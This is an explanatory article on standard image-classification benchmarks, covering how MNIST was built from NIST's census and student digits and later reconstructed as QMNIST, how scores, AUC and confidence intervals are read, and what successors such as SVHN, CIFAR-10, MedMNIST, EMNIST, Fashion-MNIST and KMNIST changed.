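# Standard image benchmarks in machine learning from MNIST to MedMNIST: what they advanced and what they left out

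## What an image benchmark is and how it is scored

An image benchmark is a set of labelled pictures, a task and a scoring rule that many research groups share to compare their methods. The most common task is classification, in which a program assigns each picture to a class, such as the digit 7 or a type of tissue. Every group uses the same training examples and the same test examples, so results from different laboratories can be compared. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, identify four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split between training and scoring examples, a metric, and a public ranking of the results.

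The standard example of an image benchmark is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Later datasets copied its format of small, ready-cropped images. The most relevant here are Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which contains digits cropped from street photographs, and MedMNIST, which contains biomedical images. Experiments on such small images take little compute, and newcomers can start without knowing anything about postal sorting or radiology.

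### From a picture to a label

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 rows and 28 columns of cells, called pixels. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the web page from which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the data, specifies that each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (full ink). The computer therefore receives a handwritten seven as a list of 784 numbers (28 × 28) and the label "7". A colour image of the same size has three numbers per pixel, or 2,352 in total.

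A classifier turns the list into a label. The simplest one on the MNIST page, a linear classifier, has 784 weights and one constant for each digit. For each digit, it multiplies every pixel by its weight, then adds up the products and the constant. It outputs the digit with the highest total. Training adjusts these 7,850 numbers step by step until the outputs fit the labels of the training images as well as possible. This classifier mislabels 12.0% of the test images. A nearest-neighbour method, which stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the stored ones most similar to it, mislabels 5.0%. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position in the image), mislabels 0.95%.

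### Training, validation and test sets

The nearest-neighbour method also shows why researchers don't score a model on the images it learned from. Every training image is its own nearest neighbour, so a version that consults only the closest image would make no errors on the training set, however badly it classified new handwriting. Benchmarks therefore keep some images out of the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and the test set to produce the score they publish.

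MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no official validation set, so researchers who want one set aside some of the training images. MedMNIST provides training, validation and test sets. Its smallest two-dimensional dataset, BreastMNIST, divides 780 ultrasound images into 546 for training, 78 for validation and 156 for testing. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks (ResNets) on the 546 images and used the 78 to decide which stage of the training to keep. Where a source dataset had no official split, they divided it at random by patient, so that images of one person would not appear in more than one set.

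The scores from those ResNets are baselines, which are published results of simple or standard methods that others compare new methods against. A leaderboard is a public table that collects such results. LeCun kept one for MNIST on his website, and the textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces it as it stood in February 1999, when the lowest error was 0.7%. The website's last entries date from 2012, and by then a committee of 35 convolutional networks had lowered the error to 0.23%.

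### Error rate, accuracy and AUC

The error rate is the share of test examples that a model classifies wrongly, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. The committee's 0.23% means 23 wrong answers in 10,000, or an accuracy of 99.77%.

On a yes-or-no task, accuracy depends on a cut-off. A model that looks for tumours in ultrasound scans usually outputs a number, and somebody has to decide how high that number must be to count as a yes. The AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not require a cut-off. Most people now interpret it as the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, the interpretation Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*.

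The AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the model gives the positive the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. For example, a model might give 0.9 and 0.4 to two scans with a tumour (the positives) and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without (the negatives), which makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that guesses at random has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

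With a cut-off of 0.5, the same model gets the scans with 0.4 and 0.7 wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. With a cut-off of 0.35, it gets only the 0.7 scan wrong, and its accuracy rises to 80%. The AUC stays at 0.83 because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of positives the model correctly flags against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

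Accuracy and AUC can also give very different impressions of a program when one class is much rarer than the other. If 95 scans in 100 are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.5. Something similar happens in ChestMNIST, which pairs each chest X-ray with fourteen yes-or-no disease labels, most of them "no". The smallest ResNet that Yang and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 94.7% there, which looks excellent, but its AUC was only 0.768.

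### How far chance can move a score

A test set is a sample. Another 10,000 digits from the same kinds of writers would give a slightly different error rate, and a reader needs to know how different before taking a small gap between two methods seriously. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval. If a model gets a share v of n test images wrong, the interval is

v ± 2·√(v(1 − v)/n)

If a model's error rate on a random sample of n images is p, its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is the typical distance between the error rate on the sample and the error rate over the whole population it was drawn from. The range within two standard errors of the sample's error rate contains the true rate for roughly 95% of samples. In *Cold Case*, a reconstruction of how MNIST came about, Yadav and Bottou (2019) work through the example of a model with 1% error on the usual 10,000 images.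 The standard error is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, so the range is 1% ± 0.2%, or 100 ± 20 wrong images.

The interval is wider for a small medical test set. On the 156 test images of BreastMNIST, the best of the seven baseline methods reached an accuracy of 86.3%, so v is 0.137. The square root of 0.137 × 0.863 / 156 is about 0.0275, which gives an interval of ±5.5 points. The true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 81% to 92%. The seven methods scored from 80.3% to 86.3%, and the interval around the best includes all but the lowest. This is weak evidence for ranking them, although comparing two models image by image on the same test set can detect smaller differences than comparing their intervals. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 4,700 test images, six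 times as many as there are in all of BreastMNIST.

The formula holds only if the test examples are independent, and often they are not. Yadav and Bottou traced 4,999 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits to just 48 writers. If one of those writers makes odd fours, a model that misreads one is likely to misread others. Yadav and Bottou expect this to do little harm in MNIST, since these writers' digits are clean and cause few of the errors. TissueMNIST, one of the MedMNIST datasets, is more worrying. Its test set has 47,280 images of kidney cells, and for the smallest ResNet's accuracy of 67.6% the formula gives an interval of only ±0.4 points. But all the cells in the dataset come from three tissue specimens, so the interval is a fair guide to the model's accuracy on more cells from those specimens, but not on cells from a fourth.

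The formula also assumes that the test set is used only once. If a researcher tries twenty versions of a model on the test images and publishes the best score, that score partly reflects luck, and the interval would have to be wider to account for it. The same problem arises when a whole field keeps testing on the same 10,000 digits.

Training also involves chance, which the interval doesn't account for. Yang, Shi and Ni (2020) tested auto-sklearn, a program that automatically searches for a suitable statistical method, in the first MedMNIST paper, *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon*. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, it had an AUC of 0.500, exactly chance, and an accuracy of 18.6%. A year later the enlarged team averaged at least three runs of each method, and the same tool had an AUC of 0.934 and an accuracy of 71.6%. The team had also changed its code and how it shrank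 the images, so not all of the increase was luck, but the difference is still a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a baseline from a single run.

### Saturation, coverage and distribution shift

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the ceiling, that it no longer separates them. MNIST is a clear example. Freiesleben and Zezulka put current methods at about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 errors in 10,000, with an interval of about 6 to 20 errors. A new method with 10 errors might therefore be better or just luckier. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and built a numerical index of saturation. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are both indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but the ceiling is still far off, they call it stagnation.

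The 2021 baselines on RetinaMNIST, a set of eye photographs graded by severity of disease, look like stagnation. All seven methods scored between 49.3% and 53.1% on 400 test images, with a confidence interval of about ±5 points on each score. The task was not solved, but the scores were too close to show which method was best. Matching human performance is a separate condition, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

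Coverage is the range of people, places, conditions and tasks that a dataset's examples represent. PneumoniaMNIST contains 5,856 chest X-rays, all of children, so a high score on it does not show whether a model would recognise pneumonia in a 70-year-old man. More test images from the same source would not settle that, and a confidence interval does not reflect this uncertainty.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. PathMNIST includes such a shift because its test images come from a different clinical centre than its training images, and centres differ in how they stain and scan tissue. BreastMNIST does not, because its training and test images come from a random split of one collection. An accuracy of 86% on PathMNIST is therefore some evidence that the model works in a second hospital, while the same accuracy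 on BreastMNIST is evidence only about more scans from the same source.

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine what can be concluded from a score. If the test images are independent of the model and of each other, come from one fixed population and are numerous enough, the score is a sound estimate of the error on new images from that population. Any larger claim, such as that a model "can read handwriting" or "can detect pneumonia", needs further argument to establish construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

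### The main datasets and the evidence about them

What researchers know about these benchmarks comes from records of how people made the datasets, published scores, historical argument and statistical theory. It also comes from replications on new test images, audits of images and labels, controlled experiments, surveys of use, and observation in hospitals and other working systems. The main datasets, by date:

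- MNIST, 1994 and 1998. The dataset was ready when Bottou joined the work in the summer of 1994, as Yadav and Bottou record, and it became widely known through a paper of 1998. It has 70,000 grey-scale digits of 28 by 28 pixels, which its makers selected and reworked from a larger US government collection.
- SVHN, 2011. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, introduced it because computers had reached roughly human performance on MNIST. It has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 easier extra ones, in colour and at 32 by 32 pixels.
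- MedMNIST, 2021. The first version, which appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and as a conference paper the next year, has ten biomedical datasets of 28 by 28 pixels.
- MedMNIST v2, 2021 to 2023. The data and a preprint came out in 2021, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MedMNIST v2*, published the journal version in January 2023. It has twelve datasets of flat images and six of three-dimensional ones, with 708,069 and 9,998 images respectively. In January 2024 the team added MedMNIST+, which offers the flat images at up to 224 by 224 pixels.

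## How MNIST was made

Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories made MNIST after three earlier sets of handwritten digits proved unsatisfactory. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) describes all three before introducing MNIST.

### The digit sets before MNIST

The first set was home-made and contained 1,200 digits. Twelve people, "cooperative friends of the researchers", wrote each digit ten times, putting every character in its own box. Researchers usually trained on the first six writers and tested on the other six, which left 600 test digits. Programs at AT&T and elsewhere soon read more than 99% of these correctly, making fewer than six errors. That was too few to tell good programs apart, so the group abandoned the set as "too easy".

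The group wanted data closer to real use, so it obtained images of handwritten zip codes from the US Postal Service and its consultants. These yielded 7,064 training digits and 2,007 test digits. A program segmented the zip codes into single digits, but it sometimes left in stray ink or cut off part of a digit. If only the vertical stroke of a 7 survived, the image looked like a 1 but was labeled 7. Such damage spoiled about 2% of the test digits. The researchers removed the worst cases from the training set but kept them in the test set for objectivity, which limited the accuracy any program could reach.

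The postal set was also too small. Once error rates fell to about 3%, a program made about 60 mistakes on the test set, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 ± 15, so two programs with 55 and 65 mistakes might have been equally good. Other laboratories also could not use the same images. The Postal Service asked AT&T not to share the digits and instead gave the uncut zip codes to other researchers, who segmented them themselves, often by hand. LeCun and colleagues concluded that no common database existed for meaningful comparisons.

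The postal digits were harder than the MNIST digits that replaced them. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people cannot recognise a noticeable fraction of the postal digits but can read essentially every digit in MNIST.

### The NIST competition

The third set came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The Census Bureau wanted to know whether machines could read handwritten census forms, and its staff had heard for almost thirty years that the technology was nearly ready. So the two agencies ran a competition. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reported the results. Christopher Burges of AT&T, later one of MNIST's three makers, sat on the organising committee.

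NIST collected the handwriting on printed forms, each with 130 digits to write, thirteen of each kind (Wagstaff, 2025, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*). The training digits came from 2,100 permanent census field workers, who filled in the form and sent it back. The test digits came from 500 high-school students, who filled in the form as a short exercise during mathematics and science classes.

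Twenty-nine groups from North America and Europe signed up. They received a disc of training characters and later one of unlabelled test characters, and 26 returned answers. Many had expected to do very well, because their error rates were below 1% on validation digits taken from the training disc. On the students' digits, about half of the systems had error rates above 5%. AT&T's four entries had error rates from 3.2% to 4.8%, and the best system in the competition had 1.56%. A person who read the first 10,000 test digits at about two per second got 1.57% wrong, so some of the students' digits were hard even for people to read, at least at that speed.

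After the competition, NIST measured the difference between the two groups of writers. Its staff took one classifier, similar to the nearest-neighbour method, trained it on the digits of 450 writers from one group, and tested it on other writers from the same group and on writers from the other group. The error rates were:

| Training digits | Tested on census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
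| 450 census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on census workers' digits made four times as many errors on students' digits as on those of other census workers, while a classifier trained on students' digits did about equally well on both groups. The students' digits apparently included most of the shapes that the census workers used, plus others that the census workers rarely or never used, such as the European seven with a crossbar. Kodak entered two versions of its system that differed only in whether crossed sevens had been added to the training data. Adding them lowered the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%.

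MNIST's makers attributed the well-established gap between the two sets of digits to the writers, who were paid census workers and "uncooperative" students. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that nobody had proved this explanation. NIST had used an older segmentation program on the census forms, and it often failed to separate digits that touched or overlapped. From 500 forms with a possible 65,000 digits, the older program extracted 53,449 and the newer one, used on the students' forms, extracted 58,646. If touching digits also tend to be badly formed, the census digits may look clean partly because the program missed the messy ones. NIST also had doubts because of the letters on the same forms. Classifiers trained on students' capitals had as much trouble recognizing census workers' capitals as the other way round, which is not what one would expect if the students were simply careless.

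### How the makers remixed the digits

The gap was a practical problem for the AT&T group. A larger model can fit its training data more closely, but it can also fit accidents of that data. The group's methods chose a model's size to suit the amount and complexity of the training data, and this works only if the test data are of the same kind. LeCun and colleagues therefore divided NIST's digits again so that both groups of writers appeared in both sets. They did so in these steps:

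1. They sorted the students' digits by writer. NIST had scrambled the order, but it also supplied the information needed to undo this. NIST's *LEGACY* archive page lists a floppy disk with the correct answers and the writer of each test character.
2. They put the digits of the first 250 students into the new training set and those of the other 250 into the new test set. Each set then had nearly 30,000 digits.
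3. They filled up both sets to 60,000 with census workers' digits, starting from digit number 0 in NIST's order for the training set and from number 35,000 for the test set. No writer appears in both sets.
4. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. NIST's images were pure black and white, 128 pixels wide and high. After shrinking, a pixel at the edge of a stroke is often only partly covered by ink, and it gets a shade of grey.
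5. They placed the digit in a field of 28 by 28 pixels so that its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, lay in the middle.
6. They published all 60,000 training images but only 10,000 of the test images.

The centring method in step 5 can affect a classifier's error rate. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so centring it by mass places it lower in the field than centring it by its outline would. Burges and Corinna Cortes had used outlines in an earlier version of the data. On the download page, LeCun and colleagues warn that nearest-neighbour methods and some others make fewer errors with the older centring, and they ask anyone who changes the centring to report it. Two published scores may therefore differ only because the researchers positioned the digits differently.

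The remix solved the group's problem, but it also removed a test of distribution shift. With NIST's original division, researchers could see how a program trained on one group of people performed on another, and it often performed much worse. In MNIST, both groups appear in training and in testing in nearly equal numbers, so a score doesn't measure that difference. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that a mismatch between training data and data in use can occur in real applications, but they thought it prudent, and usually possible, to guard against it by training on the kind of data the program will be used on.

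### Recovering the lost steps

Bottou, Cortes and colleagues first published a description of these steps in two paragraphs of a 1994 conference paper, *Comparison of classifier methods*. By 2019 nobody had the original program or the other 50,000 test images. When Yadav and Bottou followed the description exactly to rebuild MNIST from NIST's files, they got a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few. The description also omitted how the makers had cropped the images, whether they had removed specks of ink, and how they had rounded the position of the centre.

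One clue came from an old AT&T code library, which contained an unusual method of shrinking images. It calculated exactly how much of each new pixel the old pixels covered. With this method, Yadav and Bottou produced a first version that behaved like MNIST in experiments. They still could not tell which NIST digit had become which MNIST digit, because thousands of digits have nearly the same shape, so they had to compare the grey pixels along the edges. The lightest zero in their set matched the lightest zero in MNIST, and they adjusted the program until the grey pixels of such pairs agreed, which gave them a better second version.

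From then on, Yadav and Bottou could match the sets automatically. They measured the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. They also allowed for small shifts, since a digit moved by one pixel would otherwise seem very different from its match. To avoid assigning the same NIST digit to two MNIST digits, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. They then looked at the worst pairs, worked out what MNIST's makers must have done differently, corrected the program and ran the matching again. This is how they explained the extra zero: NIST's collection contained the same digit twice, and MNIST's makers had noticed and removed the copy.

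They called the result QMNIST, short for "Quasi-MNIST" according to Yadav's 2019 master's thesis. Of its 60,000 training images, 147 are shifted by one pixel relative to MNIST. In the others, the largest difference in any pixel is typically 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and never more than 3. A convolutional network does almost equally well trained on either version. It remains unexplained why MNIST has far more pixels with the value 128 than any simple procedure would produce. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), a position paper on how researchers use standard datasets, judges MNIST to be better documented than the text collection it also examines, but says some details are permanently lost.

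### What the reconstruction means for users

QMNIST records the writer, group and original NIST image of every digit, so a score on MNIST can be broken down by group. The first 5,001 test images come from students, and the other 4,999 come from 48 census workers, whose clean digits cause few errors. If a program makes 100 errors on the 10,000 images, nearly all in the students' half, its error rate is close to 2% for students and close to zero for census workers. The usual figure of 1% is an average that depends on the makers' decision to mix the groups equally. The students' half may be the better guide for a program that will read forms from the public, since Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of ordinary people filling in a census form.

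The order of the test images also matters to anyone who tests on only some of them. On the download page, LeCun and colleagues describe the first 5,000 as the cleaner census digits and the last 5,000 as the harder ones. Yadav and Bottou found the opposite, so anyone who uses only the first 5,000 is testing on the harder half.

The documentation contains other errors. The page gives about 250 writers for the training set, but Wagstaff counts 539 because the set also includes digits written by census workers. The makers' figure of 58,527 student digits is 119 too low. Yadav and Bottou counted 58,646, matching NIST's 1992 report.

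For most of the training file, students' and census workers' digits alternate, and the census digits keep NIST's original order, one writer after another. Neural networks usually adjust their weights after each small batch of images. If a user takes the images in file order, about half of each batch will probably be in one person's handwriting, so Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the training set before training.

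Because of a rounding error, the average centre of mass in MNIST lies half a pixel from the true centre of the image. Yadav and Bottou found that programs trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test set. Someone who trains a program on MNIST and then tests it on correctly centred photographs of their own handwriting is likely to have the reverse problem. Poor results may come from how the images were prepared and not from the handwriting, so it is safest to copy MNIST's procedure, including its error.

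The reconstruction also found little evidence of data leakage. NIST's whole collection of digits has only three duplicates, and the makers removed the only one in the part they used. The training and test sets also have no writers in common, so a program cannot score well on the test by memorizing a particular person's handwriting.

### What MNIST leaves out by construction

All of MNIST's writers lived in the United States. The census workers came from across the country and the students from Maryland. People elsewhere form some digits differently, and Kodak's crossed sevens show that one missing shape can affect the error rate. MNIST also has no digits written by children below high-school age. It leaves out all other scripts, including the numerals used in Arabic and Hindi, because NIST's form covered only the digits 0 to 9 and the Latin alphabet.

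MNIST lacks touching digits for two reasons. First, NIST chose to test only the recognition of single characters, although reading a census form also involves finding the right field, separating the characters and using context to correct mistakes. Second, the older segmentation program failed to separate many touching census digits, so these never reached MNIST's makers. The postal digits had included characters damaged by segmentation, and the makers had complained about this with good reason. But a mail-sorting machine has to cope with such damage, and MNIST scores don't measure how well it does.

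MNIST also has no multi-digit numbers. Wagstaff used QMNIST's records to assemble 10,000 five-digit zip codes, each from a single writer's digits. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.83% on MNIST's single digits got 3.0% of the zip codes wrong, since one wrong digit is enough to misdirect a letter. If errors were independent and equally common in both sets, the figure would be 4.1%. Wagstaff suggests that the difference is partly because zip codes contain the ten digits in different proportions. The mix of writers is probably another reason, since only about one in seven of Wagstaff's test writers is a student, whereas students wrote half of MNIST's test digits. Even these zip codes are easier than real ones because their digits are already separated.

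Finally, every image in MNIST is a digit. Forms also contain letters, smudges and crossed-out entries, and a program trained only to choose among ten digits will classify each of these as a digit. One remedy is for the program to reject images it can't classify confidently and pass them to a person. NIST's competition measured this by recording how fast each system's error rate fell as it rejected more images. The system with the lowest error rate, 1.56%, did much worse on this measure than the others because its rejections removed few of its mistakes. LeCun and colleagues also reported rejection rates for their own programs where available, but the results table on MNIST's download page includes only error rates.

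## Street View House Numbers and other datasets built to succeed MNIST

Most people who tried to replace MNIST were more concerned about how easy it had become for programs than about what it left out.

### House numbers from photographs

By 2011, Netzer and colleagues observed, more or less off-the-shelf methods were close to perfect on MNIST. They thought MNIST had been useful because a method that did better on it would probably also do better in practice, but near-perfect scores left little room for improvement. For its successor, Street View House Numbers (SVHN), they chose a task that Google wanted to automate. Google hoped to read the house numbers in its billions of street-level photographs so that its maps would place addresses more accurately.

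Netzer and colleagues downloaded a very large number of photographs from urban areas in various countries and ran a detector over them. The detector slid a window across each photograph and scored every position for how likely it was to contain a house number. A high threshold for this score would have given few false alarms, but it would also have discarded numbers that were faded, tilted or badly lit, leaving mostly numbers that a program can already find easily. They therefore set the threshold low, and 99% of the patches that passed it were false alarms. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, screened the patches, drew a box around each digit and typed in what it was. A house number was included only if two workers had transcribed it correctly.

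This produced the 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits. For the 531,131 digits of the "extra" set, the team used a much higher detection threshold. The share of real house numbers among the patches rose about fivefold, to roughly one in twenty, so the workers had far fewer false alarms to check. But the detector now found only about half as many real numbers as before and missed those with low scores, which made the extra set easier than the other two.

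SVHN comes in two formats. "Full Numbers" shows the whole house number in colour at its original size, with a box and a label for each digit. "Cropped Digits" imitates MNIST, with one labelled digit per image. To avoid stretching narrow digits such as 1, the makers extended each box to a square before resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels. The square often includes parts of neighbouring digits. Stanford's download page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, calls these "distractors". The original digits were between 9 and 403 pixels high, with a median of 28, so many of the crops are enlargements.

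The digits in Street View House Numbers are less evenly distributed than in MNIST. According to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), about 20% of the test digits are ones and only about 6% are nines. A program that always answers "1" would be right about 20% of the time, compared with 11% on MNIST.

### The first results on SVHN

For the first baselines, Netzer and colleagues converted the crops to greyscale, computed features from each one and trained a classifier on them. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of an image, such as how many edges run diagonally in its top left corner. They used four sets of features, two designed by hand and two learned from the training images.

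| Method | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary features | Hand-designed; based on a method for handwritten Japanese characters | 63.3% |
| HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) | Hand-designed; counts of edge directions in each part of the image | 85.0% |
| Stacked sparse auto-encoders | Learned by networks that reproduce their input with few active units | 89.7% |
| K-means | Learned by grouping small image patches into 500 typical patterns | 90.6% |
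| People | | 98.0% |

Binary features were popular for scanned text, where the ink is dark and the paper is light, so a program can turn every pixel black or white and keep the shape of the character. In a photograph, a shadow can be darker than the digit next to it, the digit can be lighter than the wall, and blur can merge the two. The team tried several ways of converting the crops to black and white, as well as combinations of them, and all gave similar accuracy. The conversion usually failed to separate the digit from its background, so the features described the wrong shape. Tesseract, an open-source program for reading books and scanned documents, converts its input in a similar way and did worse on whole house numbers than either HOG or learned features.

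The K-means method cut 8-by-8-pixel squares from the training images, sorted them into 500 groups and used the typical member of each group as a filter, which it applied at every position in the image. It then averaged the results within each cell of a 5-by-5 grid, so shifting a digit slightly barely changed its features. Netzer and colleagues attributed the method's small lead over the auto-encoders to this averaging. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Coates, Lee and Ng had already argued that simple factors such as the number of learned features may matter more than a model's depth.

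With 26,032 test digits, the 95% confidence interval around each learned method's score is about ±0.4 points. The 0.9-point lead is therefore probably not due to chance, although digits from the same sign are not independent. The larger lead over hand-designed features is harder to interpret, because the team screened thousands of auto-encoder variants but tested only two versions of HOG.

The human accuracy figure is a rough estimate. A few of the authors looked at digits that the best model had misclassified, cropped from the house number but kept at their original resolution. They correctly read 82% of those up to 25 pixels high, 90% of those between 26 and 50 pixels, and all of those above 75 pixels. They then estimated human accuracy on the whole test set at 98.0%, but did not report how many people took part, how many digits they read or how they calculated the estimate.

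The estimate of human accuracy is plausible. The best model missed 9.4% of the test digits, and if people misread at most 18% of these, that accounts for at most 1.7 percentage points of human error. The rest would come from digits that the model read correctly. However, the readers were researchers who knew the data, and they saw large digits in more detail than the models did. House numbers that people couldn't read reliably had also been removed, because each number needed two correct transcriptions. The estimate is good enough to show that people were well ahead in 2011, when the gap was more than seven points, but too rough to show whether a later model that is 98.5% accurate reads these digits better than people do.

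Twelve years later, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, reported that SVHN's training and test sets differ. They measured the distance between random samples of 10,000 images with a standard formula that compares the averages and spread of features from a neural network. Two samples from the training set were 3.3 apart, but a training sample and a test sample were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs, both distances were 5.2.

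The test set seems to contain the same kinds of images as the training set, but a higher proportion of easy ones. This made little difference to classifiers, which is probably why nobody had noticed. It matters more for models that learn how probable an image is. Two of the three such models the team trained gave the test images a higher probability than the training images, the reverse of what one would expect. The team's remedy was to mix the two sets and divide them again, as MNIST's makers had done with NIST's digits.

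### CIFAR-10 and the missing labels

CIFAR-10 is two years older than SVHN and corrected unreliable labels in a different dataset, Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University had collected the 80 million small colour images in Tiny Images by entering English nouns into search engines and keeping roughly the first 3,000 results for each. (The collection has since been retracted because of sensitive content, as the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page notes.) The only label on each image was the search term, which was often wrong. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, needed some reliable labels to test whether features learned from unlabelled images help a program recognise objects.

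To build CIFAR-10, Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues paid students to check images for ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each student took one class and looked through every image found with its name or a narrower term, such as "frigate" for ship. They kept an image if someone asked what it showed would be likely to answer with the class name. They rejected line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, but kept unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects. Their instructions said that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the researchers verified every label themselves.

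After removing duplicates, the team had 6,000 images per class, each 32 by 32 pixels, and randomly assigned 5,000 from each class to the training set and 1,000 to the test set. In Krizhevsky's first experiments, features learned from two million unlabelled images were far more useful than raw pixels. He presented those results as a chart. The first numerical baselines are on his download page, which lists a convolutional network with an error rate of 18%, or 11% when it also trained on altered copies of the images.

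CIFAR-10 has far more variety than MNIST, since a dog can face any direction and appear against any background. But its selection rules removed many of the cases that make recognition hard. For example, pickup trucks are in neither the automobile class nor the truck class, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model classifies vehicles that fall between the two.

### New content in MNIST's format

Other researchers kept MNIST's format but changed the content of the images. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) distinguishes datasets that share MNIST's original source from those that share only its format. Of the four datasets below, EMNIST shares the source, and the other three share only the format. All four offer greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so researchers can reuse a program written for MNIST by changing little more than the download address.

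**EMNIST** adds handwritten letters to MNIST's digits. In *EMNIST* (2017), Cohen, Afshar and colleagues noted that several groups had passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST, a level at which label errors may start to matter. They thought MNIST had become a way to check that a program works rather than a real challenge. NIST's full collection of 814,255 characters was harder, but its compressed file format dated from 1995 and was very difficult to read on modern computers.

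Cohen and colleagues converted all of it and published six versions. They recommend the Balanced version for general use. It has 131,600 characters in 47 classes and combines the capital and small forms of 15 letters, such as C and S, because they have nearly the same shape and the conversion removes the difference in size. Another version has only letters, with 145,600 characters in 26 classes, according to the readme file, *The EMNIST Dataset*.

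On EMNIST's Balanced dataset, a linear classifier had an accuracy of 50.9% and a simple network with 10,000 hidden units had 78.0%. The same linear classifier reached 85.1% on a version with only digits, so the letters did make the task harder. At every size tested, the networks did better on EMNIST's digits than on MNIST's, probably because the new conversion method makes each character fill more of the frame. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even for digits.

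**Fashion-MNIST** replaces digits with clothes. It began at the online retailer Zalando, where Han Xiao was testing programs that generate images. As he recalls in *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (2018), every program's digits looked equally good, so he tried product photographs instead. The blog post that announced the dataset, *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), argues that MNIST should be replaced because it is too easy, is overused, and does not represent modern computer vision.

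*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) contains front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products in ten classes, such as shirt, coat and sneaker, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zalando's fashion experts had already classified the products for the company's own use. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf left out white products because they hardly stood out from the light grey background. Their best baseline, a support vector machine, was 89.7% accurate, compared with 97.3% on MNIST.

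Xiao counted about 260 academic papers that cited or used the dataset in its first year. When he gave a talk at Amazon, someone asked whether it would become an excuse for researchers to avoid real problems, since they could now say they had checked their method on two MNISTs. Xiao pointed to the quality of the research and to the dataset's use in teaching, which doesn't fully answer the objection. Researchers still use the two sets together. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) tests a method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

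**KMNIST**, or Kuzushiji-MNIST, has a cultural purpose. It contains characters in Kuzushiji, a cursive Japanese script that schools stopped teaching around 1900. Only a few thousand people in Japan can now read it, according to Ueki and Kojima's *Survey on Deep Learning-based Kuzushiji Recognition* (2020), although more than 1.7 million surviving titles date from before 1867. In *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (2018), Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues reasoned that because machine-learning researchers mostly don't care what a benchmark depicts, it could depict something that matters to other people. Literary scholars had drawn boxes around the characters while transcribing old books, but had not considered the boxes worth sharing.

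The dataset has 70,000 characters from 35 books of the 18th century. To fit MNIST's ten classes, its makers chose ten of the 49 characters needed for the phonetic script hiragana. One class can include several quite different shapes, because writers derived the same character from different Chinese ones. Clanuwat and colleagues considered this a better kind of difficulty than Fashion-MNIST's, where shirts and coats look so alike at this size that people get only 83.5% right. (The support vector machine's 89.7% is higher, perhaps because it had 60,000 labelled examples from which to learn Zalando's categories.)

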